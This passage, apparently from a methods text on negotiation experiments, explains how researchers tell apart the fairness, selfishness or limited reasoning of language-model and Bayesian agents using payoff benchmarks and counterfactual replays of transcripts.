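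GPT-4o's offers also have several possible explanations, including generosity, a desire to avoid refusal, and difficulty working out what the chips were worth. Qian and colleagues say their analysis can't separate the effects of social norms from those of limited reasoning. A researcher could test these explanations by telling the model that the other players will accept any trade that gains them at least one cent, and by asking separate copies to calculate what each proposal earns. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so newer models may trade differently.

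The programs were Bayesian agents, which kept a probability for every possible set of private values. They earned the most, 74 to 80 per cent of the maximum, even though others often refused their demands. They relied on the assumption that a player accepts any trade that brings a gain, not on a concession rule. If a player refuses to give a green chip for a blue one, the program infers that blue is worth less than 50 cents to that player. This works among copies of the program because they do accept any trade that brings a gain. But a person might refuse a profitable trade because it seems unfair, and the program would wrongly infer that the person puts a low value on blue chips.

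Testing an agent only against copies of itself can also be misleading. Copies that concede readily may do well together but badly against a tougher opponent. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues studied how language models negotiate over a set of items that each side values differently. They treated the choice of which model to send as a move in a larger game, estimated that game's payoffs, and looked for its equilibria. This shows which models do well given the models other players send, but a low payoff could reflect either generosity or a lack of skill.

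Items that can't be split also make an agent's motives harder to infer. If two agents divide a lamp and a chair, and each values the lamp at 7 and the chair at 3, no division gives them equal payoffs. An agent that takes the lamp and leaves the chair may be selfish, or it may think that somebody has to have the lamp. The researcher should compare its choice with the fairest division available, and run the game again with the lamp assigned to the other agent by default.

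### Judging a transcript

To judge a finished negotiation, the researcher should first list every feasible combination of terms and its value to each side. This is easy when the experiment assigned the values, but much harder in a market like Project Deal or Project Swap, where short interviews gave only a rough idea of what people wanted.

Next, the researcher compares the actual deal with three benchmarks. Suppose the supplier and the buyer in the table of nine deals would each reject any deal worth less than 3 points to them. That leaves five acceptable deals. The fair benchmark is 8–8, the best of the even deals. A selfish supplier that knew the buyer's limit would get 10–4. A random acceptable deal gives each side 6.4 points on average. If the transcript ends in the 6–6 deal, both sides did worse than the random average. The deal matches neither the fair nor the selfish benchmark, so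 the researcher can infer little from it about what the supplier wanted.

The researcher can then replay the negotiation from a chosen turn by keeping everything up to that turn, changing one fact, and letting the agent continue. The table shows what three kinds of supplier would offer next if the replay started just before the 6–6 offer.

| Fact added | Selfish supplier | Supplier with β = 0.6 | Supplier that halves every issue |
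|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides' points for all nine deals | 10–4 or 8–8, depending on the refusals it expects | 8–8 | 6–6 |
| The same, and the buyer will accept any deal worth at least 3 points | 10–4 | 8–8 | 6–6 |

In the first replay, the supplier no longer has to guess the buyer's priorities. If it moves from 6–6 to 8–8, it had probably missed the trade, but it could still be either fair or selfish. In the second replay, the supplier also no longer risks refusal, so a selfish supplier and a fair one should now make different offers.

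A fact added to a replay has to fit what has already happened. Li and colleagues gave the changed points to an outside reader instead of the negotiator, because the negotiator's earlier moves would no longer have made sense. In a replay, a private note from the client with new information about the buyer is more believable than a new set of priorities. The researcher should compare only the agent's next offer, since the buyer's replies will soon make the replays diverge.

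As with edits to an agent's reasoning, the researcher needs control replays, some with nothing added and others with an irrelevant note of similar length. All replays from one turn share an opening price and history, so ten replays from each of ten separate negotiations are better evidence than a hundred from a single negotiation.
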